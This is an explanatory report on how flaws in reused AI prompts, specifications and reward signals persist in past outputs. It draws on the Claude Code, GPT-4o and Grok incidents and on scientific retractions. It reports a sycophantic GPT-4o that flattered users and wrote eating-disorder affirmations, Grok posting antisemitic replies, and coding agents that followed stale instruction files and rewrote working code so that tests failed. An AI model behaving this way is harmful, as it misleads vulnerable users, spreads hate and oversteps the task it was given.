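# Propagating corrections when a widely reused AI specification or prompt proves flawed

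## How one flawed instruction reaches many AI outputs

A shared instruction is any prompt, policy, specification or scoring rule that an organisation reuses to produce many outputs from an AI system. For example, a single customer-service prompt may govern every reply a company's chatbot gives in a year. A mistake in that prompt can affect all of those replies, and anything staff or other programs have since done based on them.

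Correcting a flawed instruction is often quick. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic removed a limit on answer length from the instructions of its coding tool, Claude Code, four days after adding it. The limit had hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Removing it changed what the tool wrote from then on, but not the code that customers had already accepted. Propagating a correction means carrying it beyond the instruction to the things that people and machines have already made with the faulty version.

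### What counts as a shared instruction

A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to get a response, and much of it does not come from the user. A system prompt is standing text that a developer gives the model before the user's request. Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps, for example, use one at the start of every conversation, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Coding agents, which are models that read and edit a software project's files, also load an instruction file (usually CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) in which the project's developers have written down their conventions. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examined three coding agents and found system prompts of between 245 and 1,490 lines. Even a single sentence giving the model a role can make a difference, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*.

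A specification sets out how a model or system should behave. OpenAI's public *Model Spec* (2025), for example, ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's, then the user's. Text returned by a tool has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. OpenAI trains its models towards the document and evaluates them against it, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A policy is a narrower rule for one class of cases, such as when to refund a customer, and it reaches the model when a developer copies it into a prompt or specification.

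A reward signal is a score that determines which outputs a model learns to produce more often. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Anthropic has described as the industry standard, the score comes from people's choices between two of the model's outputs. Written principles can also supply the score. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution", a long account of the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and Anthropic can train later versions on the results. One sentence in a specification can therefore affect a very large number of scores.

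Someone writes each of these things once, and software then applies it many times, usually without anyone reading it again. A prompt acts when the model answers, while a reward signal acts during training by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Reuse can also go well beyond the organisation that wrote the text. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released their documents for anyone to copy without asking permission, so neither company can reliably know who has copied them.

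### Kinds of flaw

Some instructions are wrong from the start. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists false statements of fact as a prompt defect. A model may accept the false premise, reason from it correctly and reach a coherent but wrong answer. Developers sometimes knowingly accept an instruction that is wrong in some cases. Claude Code's system prompt used to include a rule against writing code comments by default, with a maximum of one short line. Anthropic concedes in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) that the rule was wrong for some requests, since very complex code may need a longer explanation. The company kept it because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it.

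Undefined terms are harder to spot. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to trade one value against another. Three models from different companies then judged whether answers to samples of these requests complied with OpenAI's specification. Any two of the judges agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the same principles. The requests were designed to be difficult, so everyday ones would probably produce more agreement. Still, if competent readers disagree about what an instruction required, they will also disagree about which of its past outputs were mistakes, and a new definition will settle the question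 only for future outputs.

An instruction can also be right at first and become wrong later. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company code repositories in which developers had never changed 73.8% of AI configuration files after first saving them. To measure the effect of an outdated file, Xu and Wu built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and the existing code used another. Two coding agents then added a feature to each project. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. One of them, Claude Code, pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Xu and Wu attribute this to how developers train models to rank sources. The model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output, which it is trained to rank lower.

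In other cases the model changes while the project stays the same. OpenAI's specification advised earlier models to show their work before answering hard problems that need calculation. OpenAI notes that newer models learn to do this in training. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for models that predate the company's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer.

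Finally, some lines do harm only alongside others, as the length limit in Claude Code did. In that tool's February 2026 system prompt, Mason found an instruction to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool and another, in the passages on saving and submitting code, to "NEVER use" it. A model working on those tasks has to break one of the two, and no error message results. Someone who read either passage alone would find nothing wrong. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that the same holds for whole systems, because the model's provider, the application's developer and the user all add components, and some behaviour appears only when the components run together.

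Combining instructions also makes them risky to correct. Mason found, in three places, slightly different wordings of the rule that the agent must read a file before editing it. A developer who changes one and misses the others creates a new contradiction. Anthropic has since cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, citing repetition and conflicting instructions among its reasons.

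### Five places where a flaw can lodge

A model reads its instructions when it produces an output, and the output then exists separately from them. When a developer amends a prompt, the letters, database entries and code already produced with it do not update automatically, as spreadsheet cells do when a figure they depend on changes. Of the five places where a flaw can persist, correcting the instruction therefore changes only live behaviour, meaning how the system handles new requests.

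Even live behaviour changes only where the correction is applied. Tian and colleagues describe software where developers pasted the same prompt into several files, so fixing one file leaves the other copies unchanged. Anthropic states that updates to the system prompt of Claude's apps do not apply to the interface other companies' programs use to call the model.

A flawed instruction can also affect the answers, records and files that the system has already saved, which are called stored outputs. In the experiment by Xu and Wu, the second agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, added new code in the outdated style and, in 20 of its 80 runs, also rewrote existing code to match the instruction file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. Correcting the file afterwards would not restore the old code. Xu and Wu propose a standing sentence that tells agents to follow the existing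 code wherever documentation and code disagree, and it raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. But if an agent had already rewritten the code to match the flawed file, the sentence would presumably lead later agents to copy the mistake. The experiment did not test that case.

An organisation often cannot undo actions a model has already taken. A model that can operate tools may have sent an email or deleted a file, and OpenAI gives both as examples of effects that are "difficult or impossible to reverse". The organisation can send a correction by email, but the recipient may already have acted on the original.

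Derived artifacts are the summaries, reports, code changes, training examples and other things that people or programs build from an earlier output. Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. One service looks up the employee's recent messages, another classifies the situation as a crisis, and the chain ends with a formal report on file. If the classification was wrong, correcting the classifier does not remove the report. Other such reports may also be hard to find, because each company in the chain typically sees only the components it manages.

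A flaw can spread furthest from its origin through training data. An organisation can train a new model on an earlier model's outputs, as Anthropic does with responses that Claude writes to fit the constitution. If a flawed instruction shaped those outputs, the new model may learn the flaw and keep showing it even when its own prompt is sound. A faulty reward signal leads to the same result more directly, since training builds its effect straight into the model's weights.

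### An invented example: 200,000 complaints

In this invented example, a company uses a language model to sort customer complaints. Version 7 of its prompt includes a mistaken instruction to close any complaint that lacks an order number. The model sorts 200,000 complaints with this version over 40 days, and 20,000 of them lack an order number. Before anyone notices the mistake, the results have gone into six weekly reports, a staffing plan and 5,000 training examples for a later model.

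All 200,000 results are exposed outputs because the system produced them while the flawed instruction was in force, whether or not they came out wrong. A damaged output is an exposed output that is wrong because of the flaw. There may be far fewer damaged outputs than exposed ones. For example, a complaint about a late parcel with an order number may have gone to the right department under version 7. A complaint without an order number may have been spam, which the model would also have closed under a correct prompt. The company can identify exposed outputs from dates and version numbers, but to identify the damaged ones, it has to work out what a correct instruction would have produced in each case.

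This example includes all four places that the correction does not reach. The entries in the complaints database are stored outputs, and turning a customer away is an action. The weekly reports and the staffing plan are derived artifacts, as are the 5,000 examples, which are also training data. Replacing version 7 with a corrected version 8 changes none of these.

Whether the company can find them depends on what records it kept. A provenance record lists what went into an output, including the version of the instruction, the model, the inputs and the time. With such a record for every complaint, the company could list everything that version 7 sorted. A dependency graph links each item to the items built from it. Links would run from version 7 to each complaint it sorted, from the complaints to the weekly reports that counted them, and from the reports to the staffing plan if the planners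 used those reports. The company could follow these links to find the exposed outputs and everything built on them, but the links alone would not show which of those items are wrong.

### Four answers

Once the company has corrected the line, it has four main options:

- Fix forward: use version 8 from now on and leave past outputs as they are.
- Publish a notice: state publicly that version 7 was defective, and leave it to those who relied on its results to act.
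- Trace: identify the complaints, reports, plans and training examples that rest on version 7.
- Reopen: take the affected decisions again, starting with customers whose complaints the model closed.

A company can combine these responses. Disagreement over which to use is partly about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, but much of it is about facts. A notice helps only if it reaches the people who reuse the instruction or its outputs, and an organisation that never knew who they were may be unable to find them. The case for reopening exposed outputs depends on how many are damaged and whether anyone can tell which. Tracing repairs nothing by itself, but it is worth doing if the organisation can then repair what it finds, which may require inputs that nobody stored. The 5,000 training examples pose a separate difficulty, because deleting them does not remove what a model has already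 learned from them.

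## The case for fixing the instruction and leaving past outputs alone

AI companies usually fix the flaw for future outputs and leave past ones alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, published explanations of four such failures in 2025 and 2026. Each time, the company corrected the instruction or withdrew the model, and promised better safeguards. The companies did not tell users in any of these accounts which earlier outputs to check.

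The accounts resemble the postmortems that software engineers write after an outage, as the software developer Willison (2025) remarked about OpenAI's. A postmortem covers what broke, why nobody caught it and how the team will prevent a repeat. There is usually little output to review after an outage, but a flawed instruction leaves behind outputs that postmortems don't customarily cover.

### Anthropic's length limit

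In spring 2026 Anthropic was preparing Claude Code for a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. This helped the model with hard problems, but to shorten the output, Anthropic added an instruction to the tool's system prompt, among other measures. The instruction began "Length limits: keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and continued "Keep final responses to ≤100 words unless the task requires more detail." A tool call is a step in which the model runs a command or opens a file, so the 25-word limit restricted how much the model could write while it worked.

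Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no loss of quality in its evaluations, and released it alongside Opus 4.7 on 16 April. By then the company had been investigating complaints about Claude Code for more than a month. It eventually traced them to three changes, the last of which was the length limit. From 4 March to 7 April, the tool did less reasoning by default before it acted. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug made the model keep losing its earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. These changes affected different users at different times, and at first Anthropic could not tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its staff did not reproduce the problems in their own use of the tool either.

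Customers found the delay frustrating. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. The company rejected the charge that it had not been open about the problems.

Engineers found the effect of the length limit through ablation, removing lines from the prompt and rerunning the tests to see what each line did. They used a broader set of evaluations than before the release, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the instruction in its 20 April release. Three days later it published its account and reset all subscribers' usage limits, which partly made up for the idle-session bug. Anthropic believes that bug had used up subscribers' allowances faster than normal.

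Anthropic also announced new controls. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it continues the line-by-line ablations. Any change that might make the tool less capable gets a trial period and a gradual release. More staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and new software makes prompt changes easier to review and audit. These controls should make future flaws less likely or shorter-lived.

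The correction may have been incomplete. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a Reddit user who found that the prompt contained instructions to be brief even after the announced reversal. The user quoted the words "short and concise", which do not appear in the instruction Anthropic removed, so this may have been a separate line. Such a line could still matter, since the length limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

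### OpenAI's flattering model and xAI's two prompt failures

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that used a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

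By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown OpenAI that the model was misbehaving. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. Free users had the old version back by 29 April and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Restoring the old version removed what the faulty signal had taught the model, while the new prompt could only steer the model's behavior.

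xAI's Grok answers people publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games, as Newsday (2025) reported. The replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. In a statement quoted by IT-Online, xAI said it would publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

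Less than two months later, on the night of 7 July, a software update added discarded instructions to Grok's input. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI noticed the next morning and used ablations to identify three lines as the cause, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched off Grok's replies. That night the Grok account announced that xAI was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts", according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

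The safeguards that xAI promised in May did not prevent the July failure, which came from a software update, not an employee's edit to the prompt. Willison noticed that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so outsiders could not have used that history to work out what Grok was following. Yet xAI and Anthropic were the only two of eight AI developers that shared system prompts for their leading products in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

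| Flaw | Time live | How it came to light | What the company reversed | Advice on which past outputs to recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code length limit, April 2026 | 4 days | Ablations during an investigation of user complaints | The instruction | None |
| Flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 5 days, with a prompt change after 3 | User feedback and internal monitoring | The whole model update | None |
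| Grok's "white genocide" replies, May 2025 | Less than a day | Users saw off-topic replies on X | The change to the prompt | None, but someone deleted many replies |
| Grok's antisemitic replies, July 2025 | 16 hours | xAI saw the replies, then ran ablations | The discarded instructions and the code that added them | None, but xAI said it was removing posts |

### Reasons to stop there

Speed is a good reason to correct the instruction first. The longer a flawed instruction stays live, the more outputs it affects, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the update that made it flatter them, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Changing the prompt on Sunday night probably helped those users more than reviewing Saturday's conversations could have.

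Many chat answers are also useful only briefly, as when someone asks what an error message means, reads the reply and moves on. The companies' accounts include no figures on how often people return to old answers, so the idea that most are read once is an assumption, though a plausible one for a general chatbot. If it is right, asking people to recheck a week of conversations would send millions of them back to text that no longer matters to them.

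Code lasts longer, but programmers can read a proposed change and run the project's tests before adding it to the main version. Nobody needs to track down a bad change that a programmer already rejected.

When a flaw lowers quality only slightly, it is also hard to tell which outputs it made worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coding tool succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks under a sound prompt and at 77 under a flawed one. Someone who checks all 100 results from the flawed prompt will find 23 failures, of which about 20 would have happened anyway. A company could estimate from a sample how many failures the flaw caused, but it could not tell from the code which ones they were. Grok's faulty replies in May were easier to identify, because anyone could see that an answer about South Africa did not belong under a question about baseball.

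### What providers keep and may read

Reviewing past outputs requires records, and providers delete many of them quickly. Businesses that build products on Claude or GPT models reach them through an API, an interface for other companies' software. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, misuse and separate agreements, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse. Both companies offer some customers zero data retention. Under these terms, Anthropic stores neither the prompt nor the answer after returning the answer, according to its *API and data retention*. It normally requires 30 days of storage for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2.

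A provider that holds a conversation may still have no right to read it. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule in June 2026 to detect misuse that shows only across many requests. By default, its staff cannot read the conversations of customers whose data it had not previously stored, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. OpenAI also excludes some customers' logs from human review unless the law requires it. Checking whether a length limit made a customer's code slightly worse is a different purpose from detecting misuse, and customers might well object to it.

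A court case left OpenAI with a store of old conversations that it cannot use in this way. The New York Times, which is suing the company, obtained a court order requiring it to preserve user data. The order ended in September 2025, but OpenAI still holds limited user data from April to September of that year. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), only a small legal and security team can access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. The flattering update falls within those months, so the store may include some of its answers.

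Users often want companies to keep less of their data. According to a company statement quoted by Willison, in July 2026 xAI stopped storing data by default from its coding tool, Grok Build, and was deleting all the coding data it had kept. Deleting those records protects privacy, but it also prevents xAI from using them to trace an earlier flaw.

Retention limits are a weaker excuse for leaving past outputs alone in chat apps. Users of Claude's consumer apps can delete their chats at any time, and Anthropic then removes them from its storage within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. OpenAI has a similar rule for ChatGPT. Chats normally stay in the user's account unless someone deletes them. Anthropic keeps the data of companies on Claude's Enterprise plan indefinitely unless they set a time limit. Many people who talked to the flattering version of GPT-4o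 could therefore still open those conversations after OpenAI withdrew it.

Anthropic keeps commercial customers' Claude Code data for 30 days as standard, according to its *Data usage* page. If those terms already applied in April, the company still had data from all four days of the length limit when it published its account on 23 April. It would already have deleted data from the first 20 days of the reduced reasoning, which began on 4 March.

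Claude Code also saves a transcript of each session on the user's own computer, again for 30 days by default, so customers can study past sessions without Anthropic's help. InfoQ reported that Stella Laurenzo, for example, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. Detecting this shift is not the same as finding the faulty code, but her audit shows that customers can review past sessions when a provider cannot, provided they hear about the flaw before the transcripts expire.

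### Outputs that outlive the correction

People keep the code that a coding tool writes, so the argument that people read an answer once does not apply to it. Whether the code that customers merged under the length limit was worse depends partly on who reviewed it. According to Nolan, Dave Kennedy, the head of the security company TrustedSec, warned that novices would miss the flaws and end up "introducing serious defects" into live software. Kennedy's team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. That figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 3%, because it combines defects, security problems and task completion, and Nolan's report does not link it to the length limit.

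In an automated pipeline, some outputs pass straight to the next program without review. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ, complaining about Claude Code handing tasks to a cheaper model, wrote that drops in quality in such pipelines are "silent until 3 tasks downstream". The same would be true of drops caused by a flawed prompt.

Review is also weak when the flaw makes an answer more pleasing. Early users liked the flattering GPT-4o, and someone whose plan ChatGPT has just praised has little reason to question the praise. OpenAI later admitted that it had not focused enough on how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations about hunger, and ChatGPT wrote lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". The test does not show that anyone was harmed, but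 if someone with a real eating disorder had received that answer, they would not have known to disregard it just because OpenAI restored the old model.

Grok's replies were easier to deal with than merged code or a filed report because they were public, they were on a network owned by the same company, and readers could recognise the offensive ones on sight. But deleting a reply does not correct what people have already read or copied.

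The companies' accounts do not show how much lasting damage the four flaws did. Anthropic gave the dates, the affected models and the version of Claude Code that contained the fix, so customers can find sessions that ran under the length limit. It did not publish the number of those sessions or an estimate of how much merged code was worse. OpenAI did not publish a count of flattering conversations or any evidence about what users did with the advice. A 3% drop on one evaluation does not measure lasting damage, since a project with thorough tests might have kept none of the bad code.

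Fixing only the instruction is easiest to defend for everyday chat and for losses as small and scattered as the one Anthropic measured. It is harder to defend for code that handles payments or passwords, where one surviving defect can do serious harm. Anthropic had already published the dates, so it could have added a sentence advising customers to review any such code written from 16 to 20 April. It would not have needed to read any conversations to do this.

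## The case for publishing a notice, and what retractions show

None of the four company accounts included a notice, such as a sentence advising Claude Code customers to review certain code, so they offer no evidence of how well notices work for AI outputs. Scientific retractions provide a good deal of evidence about notices. *Quantifying the Dynamics of Harm Caused by Retracted Research* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that journals had retracted more than 60,000 papers by January 2025, and researchers have studied later citations of retracted papers since the 1990s. As with a flawed prompt, many people may have built on a retracted paper without ever contacting its authors.

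### How a retraction works

A retraction formally withdraws a published paper. According to the encyclopedia article *Retraction in academic publishing*, the journal's editors, the authors or their institution can initiate it, and the editors or authors then write a notice giving the reason. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors, issued guidelines on these notices in 2009. *Retracted Citations and Self-citations in Retracted Publications* (Sharma and Khurana, 2025) reports that, under these guidelines, a notice should distinguish misconduct from honest error, be free to read and link to the retracted paper.

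A retracted paper usually stays online with a label. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes how one retracted article appeared in three places. The publisher's page had a red banner with a link to the notice. PubMed, an index of biomedical papers, showed a large warning at the top of the article's record. LibKey Nomad, a browser extension, added a warning to the list of search results.

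Software can produce such warnings because most modern papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that is the same wherever the paper appears. A database can use the DOI to match a notice to its paper, and reference lists then show which later papers cited that paper.

Journals may take a long time to retract a paper. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. About 55% of the retractions came within two years of publication, but in 2020 one journal retracted a paper from 1975.

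### What a notice can do

Publishing a notice takes about the same work whether ten people or ten thousand have used the source, but checking each use takes far more. Hugo Studd and three colleagues tracked citations of 172 clinical trials by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi. One of the team wrote in a comment that reviewing the roughly 11,000 citing articles was "beyond our capability". The comment appears under *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds*, an article on Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions.

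A notice can also reach people the issuer cannot identify. A journal has no list of everyone who has read a paper, just as OpenAI and Anthropic have no list of everyone who has copied their published specifications. Anyone who looks up the paper can find the notice, including someone who first hears of it ten years later.

Labelling a retracted paper also preserves the record better than deleting it. Hsiao and Schneider found 722 passages in which authors cited a retracted paper and acknowledged the retraction. In 35, they explained why they had excluded the paper from their analysis, and in 24 they warned that an earlier review, guideline or paper had included it. Readers can check such statements only if the original is still available. After someone deleted many of Grok's "white genocide" replies, outsiders could no longer study the full set.

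Publicity seems to make notices more effective. The best-known example is Andrew Wakefield's paper linking the MMR vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. In a study that Hsiao and Schneider summarise, 38% of citations from 2005 to 2010 acknowledged the retraction, compared with 72% from 2011 to 2018. For two retracted Covid-19 papers, 48% of citations did. But few retractions get that much attention.

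### Do citations fall after a retraction?

Several studies have found that citations fall after a retraction. Hsiao and Schneider cite work by Dinh and colleagues (2019) and by Candal-Pedreira and colleagues (2020), and Sharma and Khurana cite Kühberger and colleagues (2022). But Bolboacă and colleagues (2019) found that citations often rose, and Studd and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful effect. The studies made different comparisons.

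| Study | Papers | Comparison | Citations after the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinh and colleagues | 250 retracted biomedical papers | The same papers, over an equal period before retraction | Fell for 240 papers (96%) |
| Candal-Pedreira and colleagues | 304 papers retracted from 2014 to 2016 | The same papers before retraction | Fell only for papers in the top quarter of journals |
| Bolboacă and colleagues | 54 retracted papers on radiology imaging | The same papers before retraction | Higher than before for 30 papers |
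| Kühberger and colleagues | Retracted papers | Papers without a retraction | About 60% lower |
| Studd and colleagues | 102 trials with a notice, all by one author | 70 trials by the same author without a notice | No meaningful difference |

Comparing the same papers' citations before and after retraction cannot separate the effect of the notice from the effect of age. Citations usually build up for some years and then decline. If a journal retracts a paper at its citation peak, citations will probably fall afterwards even if the notice has no effect. If the journal retracts it within months of publication, citations may rise because the paper had little time to attract any before the notice.

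Hsiao and Schneider's data show how much a paper's age can matter. They matched retracted papers with unretracted ones that had the same publication year and number of citations. From 2013 to 2020, the share of papers still attracting citations fell from 80% to 25% among retracted papers and from 60% to 26% among the matched papers. Part of each decline is artificial, because a paper counts as inactive if nobody cited it again before the data ended. Still, because the share also fell among the matched papers, retraction alone cannot explain the decline among retracted ones.

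Comparing retracted papers with others helps with this problem, but Kühberger and Studd both did this and got opposite results. The timing of the notices is one likely reason. Journals published notices on Asemi's trials an average of five years after the trials appeared. Citations of the trials peaked after 45 to 65 months, with or without a notice, so many notices probably came when citations were about to fall anyway. Studd and colleagues suggest that by then the trials were already embedded in the literature and in databases.

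The choice of comparison group may also have hidden an effect of the notices. In 2019 the researchers had reported all 172 trials to the journals, including the 70 that later received no notice. If some scientists stopped trusting Asemi's work altogether, citations of those 70 would have fallen too. Jodi Schneider, who worked on the PubMed study with Hsiao, doubts that the result generalises from one author. Studd's team replies that 25 publishers and 65 journals published the trials.

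Another study in Hsiao and Schneider's review compared citations of 387 clinical trials before and after retraction. Citations fell, and fell further for trials in mass retractions that received wide media coverage. Together, these results suggest that an early, well-publicised notice reduces use of a source, while a late, obscure one does little. The notices were not randomly assigned, so this is an interpretation. If it is correct, AI companies are well placed, because they can date some flaws to the day and publish a notice within a week.

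### Citations that do not mention the retraction

A citation count does not show whether the citing author knew about the retraction, so some researchers have read the sentences around each citation. According to Sharma and Khurana, Budd and colleagues (1998) found that authors made 94% of citations to retracted papers unknowingly. A 1999 article by the same group covered 235 retracted papers with 2,034 later citations. Of 299 citations in a core set of clinical journals, 19 (about 6%) acknowledged the retraction. The 94% is therefore probably the share of citations that did not mention the retraction, and some of the citing authors may have known about it.

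Hsiao and Schneider repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They took 13,252 passages from open-access articles that cited a retracted paper after the calendar year of its retraction. They used software to look for words such as "retracted" or "withdrawn" in or near the citation, and for references to the retraction notice, then checked the matches by hand. Only 722 passages, or 5.4%, acknowledged the retraction, close to the figure from the 1990s. The search could have missed unusual wording, but probably not often enough to change the result much.

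Direct evidence of what authors knew is rarer. According to Sharma and Khurana, Cassai and colleagues (2022) found that 89% of authors in anaesthesiology and intensive care who had cited retracted articles did not know about the retractions.

A paper can cite a retracted paper without depending on it. Only 5% of the passages that Hsiao and Schneider collected were in a section they could identify as methods, where authors explain what they used. Many more were in introductions and discussions, and removing a background reference may not change a paper's main result. Notices often fail to reach the text, since 94.6% of the passages did not acknowledge the retraction, but that figure does not measure how many papers are wrong.

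A growing number of articles cite work that has already been retracted. *Postretraction References in Biomedical and Clinical Sciences*, a study by Cabanac and Weber-Boer for the Peer Review Congress, analysed 12,240,884 articles published from 2005 to 2024. The number citing already retracted work rose from 674 in 2005 to 13,927 in 2024. That is an increase from 0.18% of all articles to about 1.4%, although the abstract gives 1.69% for 2024. The rise does not prove that notices have become less effective, because there are now far more retracted papers to cite.

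Wikipedia is a useful comparison because almost anyone can correct a page in minutes. According to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, Haohan Shi and colleagues found 1,181 citations of retracted papers there. Editors had added just over half of them before the retraction. A fifth were added after the retraction without a warning, and just over a quarter noted the retraction. For citations that predated the retraction, the median time to a correction was 3.68 years, with medians of 228 days in the physical sciences and 2,720 days (over seven years) in the life sciences.

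Patents are harder to change than a Wikipedia page. Retraction Watch's *Just over 400 U.S. patents contain citations to retracted scientific papers* reports on a study that found 401 US patents citing retracted papers. For 114 of them, the retraction came after the patent office had granted the patent, so even a perfect check of the references during examination would have missed it.

### Why notices miss people

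Many researchers work from saved copies, which do not change when the publisher adds a retraction banner to its website. Sharma and Khurana also mention uncorrected versions on open-access platforms. Even official copies can lack a label. Hsiao and Schneider cite a check of 150 retracted papers in which publishers had labelled 88% of the PDFs. PubMed had labelled all 150, while another medical database, EBSCO CINAHL, had labelled none.

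Other authors had already submitted their manuscripts when the notice appeared. In one study, medical journals took a median of 224 days to publish a submission, and the longest delay was 1,034 days. Hsiao and Schneider excluded citations from the calendar year of the retraction for this reason, but a slow journal could still publish a citation two years later in a paper submitted before the notice. To catch the retraction, the author would have to recheck the reference list just before publication.

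An author may also copy a reference from another paper's list without opening the original, and so miss the banner on the publisher's page. None of these studies counted how often that happens.

Second-hand use is harder to detect because a paper can use information without citing its original source. Schneider and colleagues (2020) followed citations of a clinical trial that a journal had retracted in 2008 for falsified data. They took 35 papers that described the trial's methods or results after the retraction, and found 161 citations of those papers. Of these, 23 relied on information from the trial without citing the trial itself. A tool that compares reference lists with a database of retractions would miss those 23.

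Huang and colleagues started from 39,449 retracted papers and tried to measure effects up to six citation steps away. They defined "harm" as the gap between the citations a later paper received and the number expected for its journal, field and period. In the fourth year after publication, the median gap was 19% among papers that cited a retracted paper directly and 47% among those six steps away.

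This is weak evidence that errors spread so far, because a paper can be correct and still attract few citations. The gap also grows with distance, which is odd because a retracted paper should have less influence at each step. If the expected number is an average, most papers would fall below it anyway, because a few heavily cited papers raise the average. The trial that Schneider and colleagues followed is a single case, but they could see what information had passed from one paper to the next.

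Some people receive the notice and do nothing. Huang and colleagues cite a test in which researchers flagged 88 articles that cited retracted papers and emailed the articles' authors. They received replies about 44 of the articles, and 11 were corrected. Sharma and Khurana cite an estimate that about 18% of authors cite their own retracted work after the retraction, which they almost certainly know about.

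### Making notices easier for software to read

Most repairs aim to put warnings where researchers already work. According to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2022), the Retraction Watch Database contained more than 37,000 retractions by December 2022 and supplied alerts in EndNote, Papers, Zotero and LibKey. The first three are reference managers, programs researchers use to store papers and build reference lists. An alert there can reach someone who saved a paper years ago and has not visited the publisher's site since.

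These alerts work only if every database in between passes the information on. A reader of Retraction Watch reported downloading 47 references to retracted papers in bulk from the index Web of Science. The retractions appeared only in the article-type field, and EndNote showed no alert. The reader found that references downloaded one at a time from the journal were clearly marked. One of Studd's co-authors added that many editors' notes that publishers had posted on the web pages of Asemi's trials never reached the indexes.

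NISO, a US standards organisation for publishers and libraries, has issued guidance called CREC on how to communicate retractions and expressions of concern. It addresses this kind of failure, in which a notice exists but does not accompany the paper's record. Studd's co-author hoped the guidance would help. The study does not show whether it has, because the notices tracked were on papers that were already years old.

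RetractionBot compares the database with Wikipedia's citations and flags matches for editors. Cabanac and Weber-Boer want publishers to run similar checks before they publish an article, and again on articles already in print. The second check would catch sources retracted after the article came out.

Cochrane has gone further. It publishes more than 9,500 systematic reviews, which assess the combined evidence on a medical treatment and often inform official guidelines. Cochrane first used Retraction Watch's data to flag retracted studies in its database of clinical trials. In 2026 it also began identifying the reviews that rely on those studies. It found dozens and will now examine whether their conclusions still hold, Retraction Watch reports.

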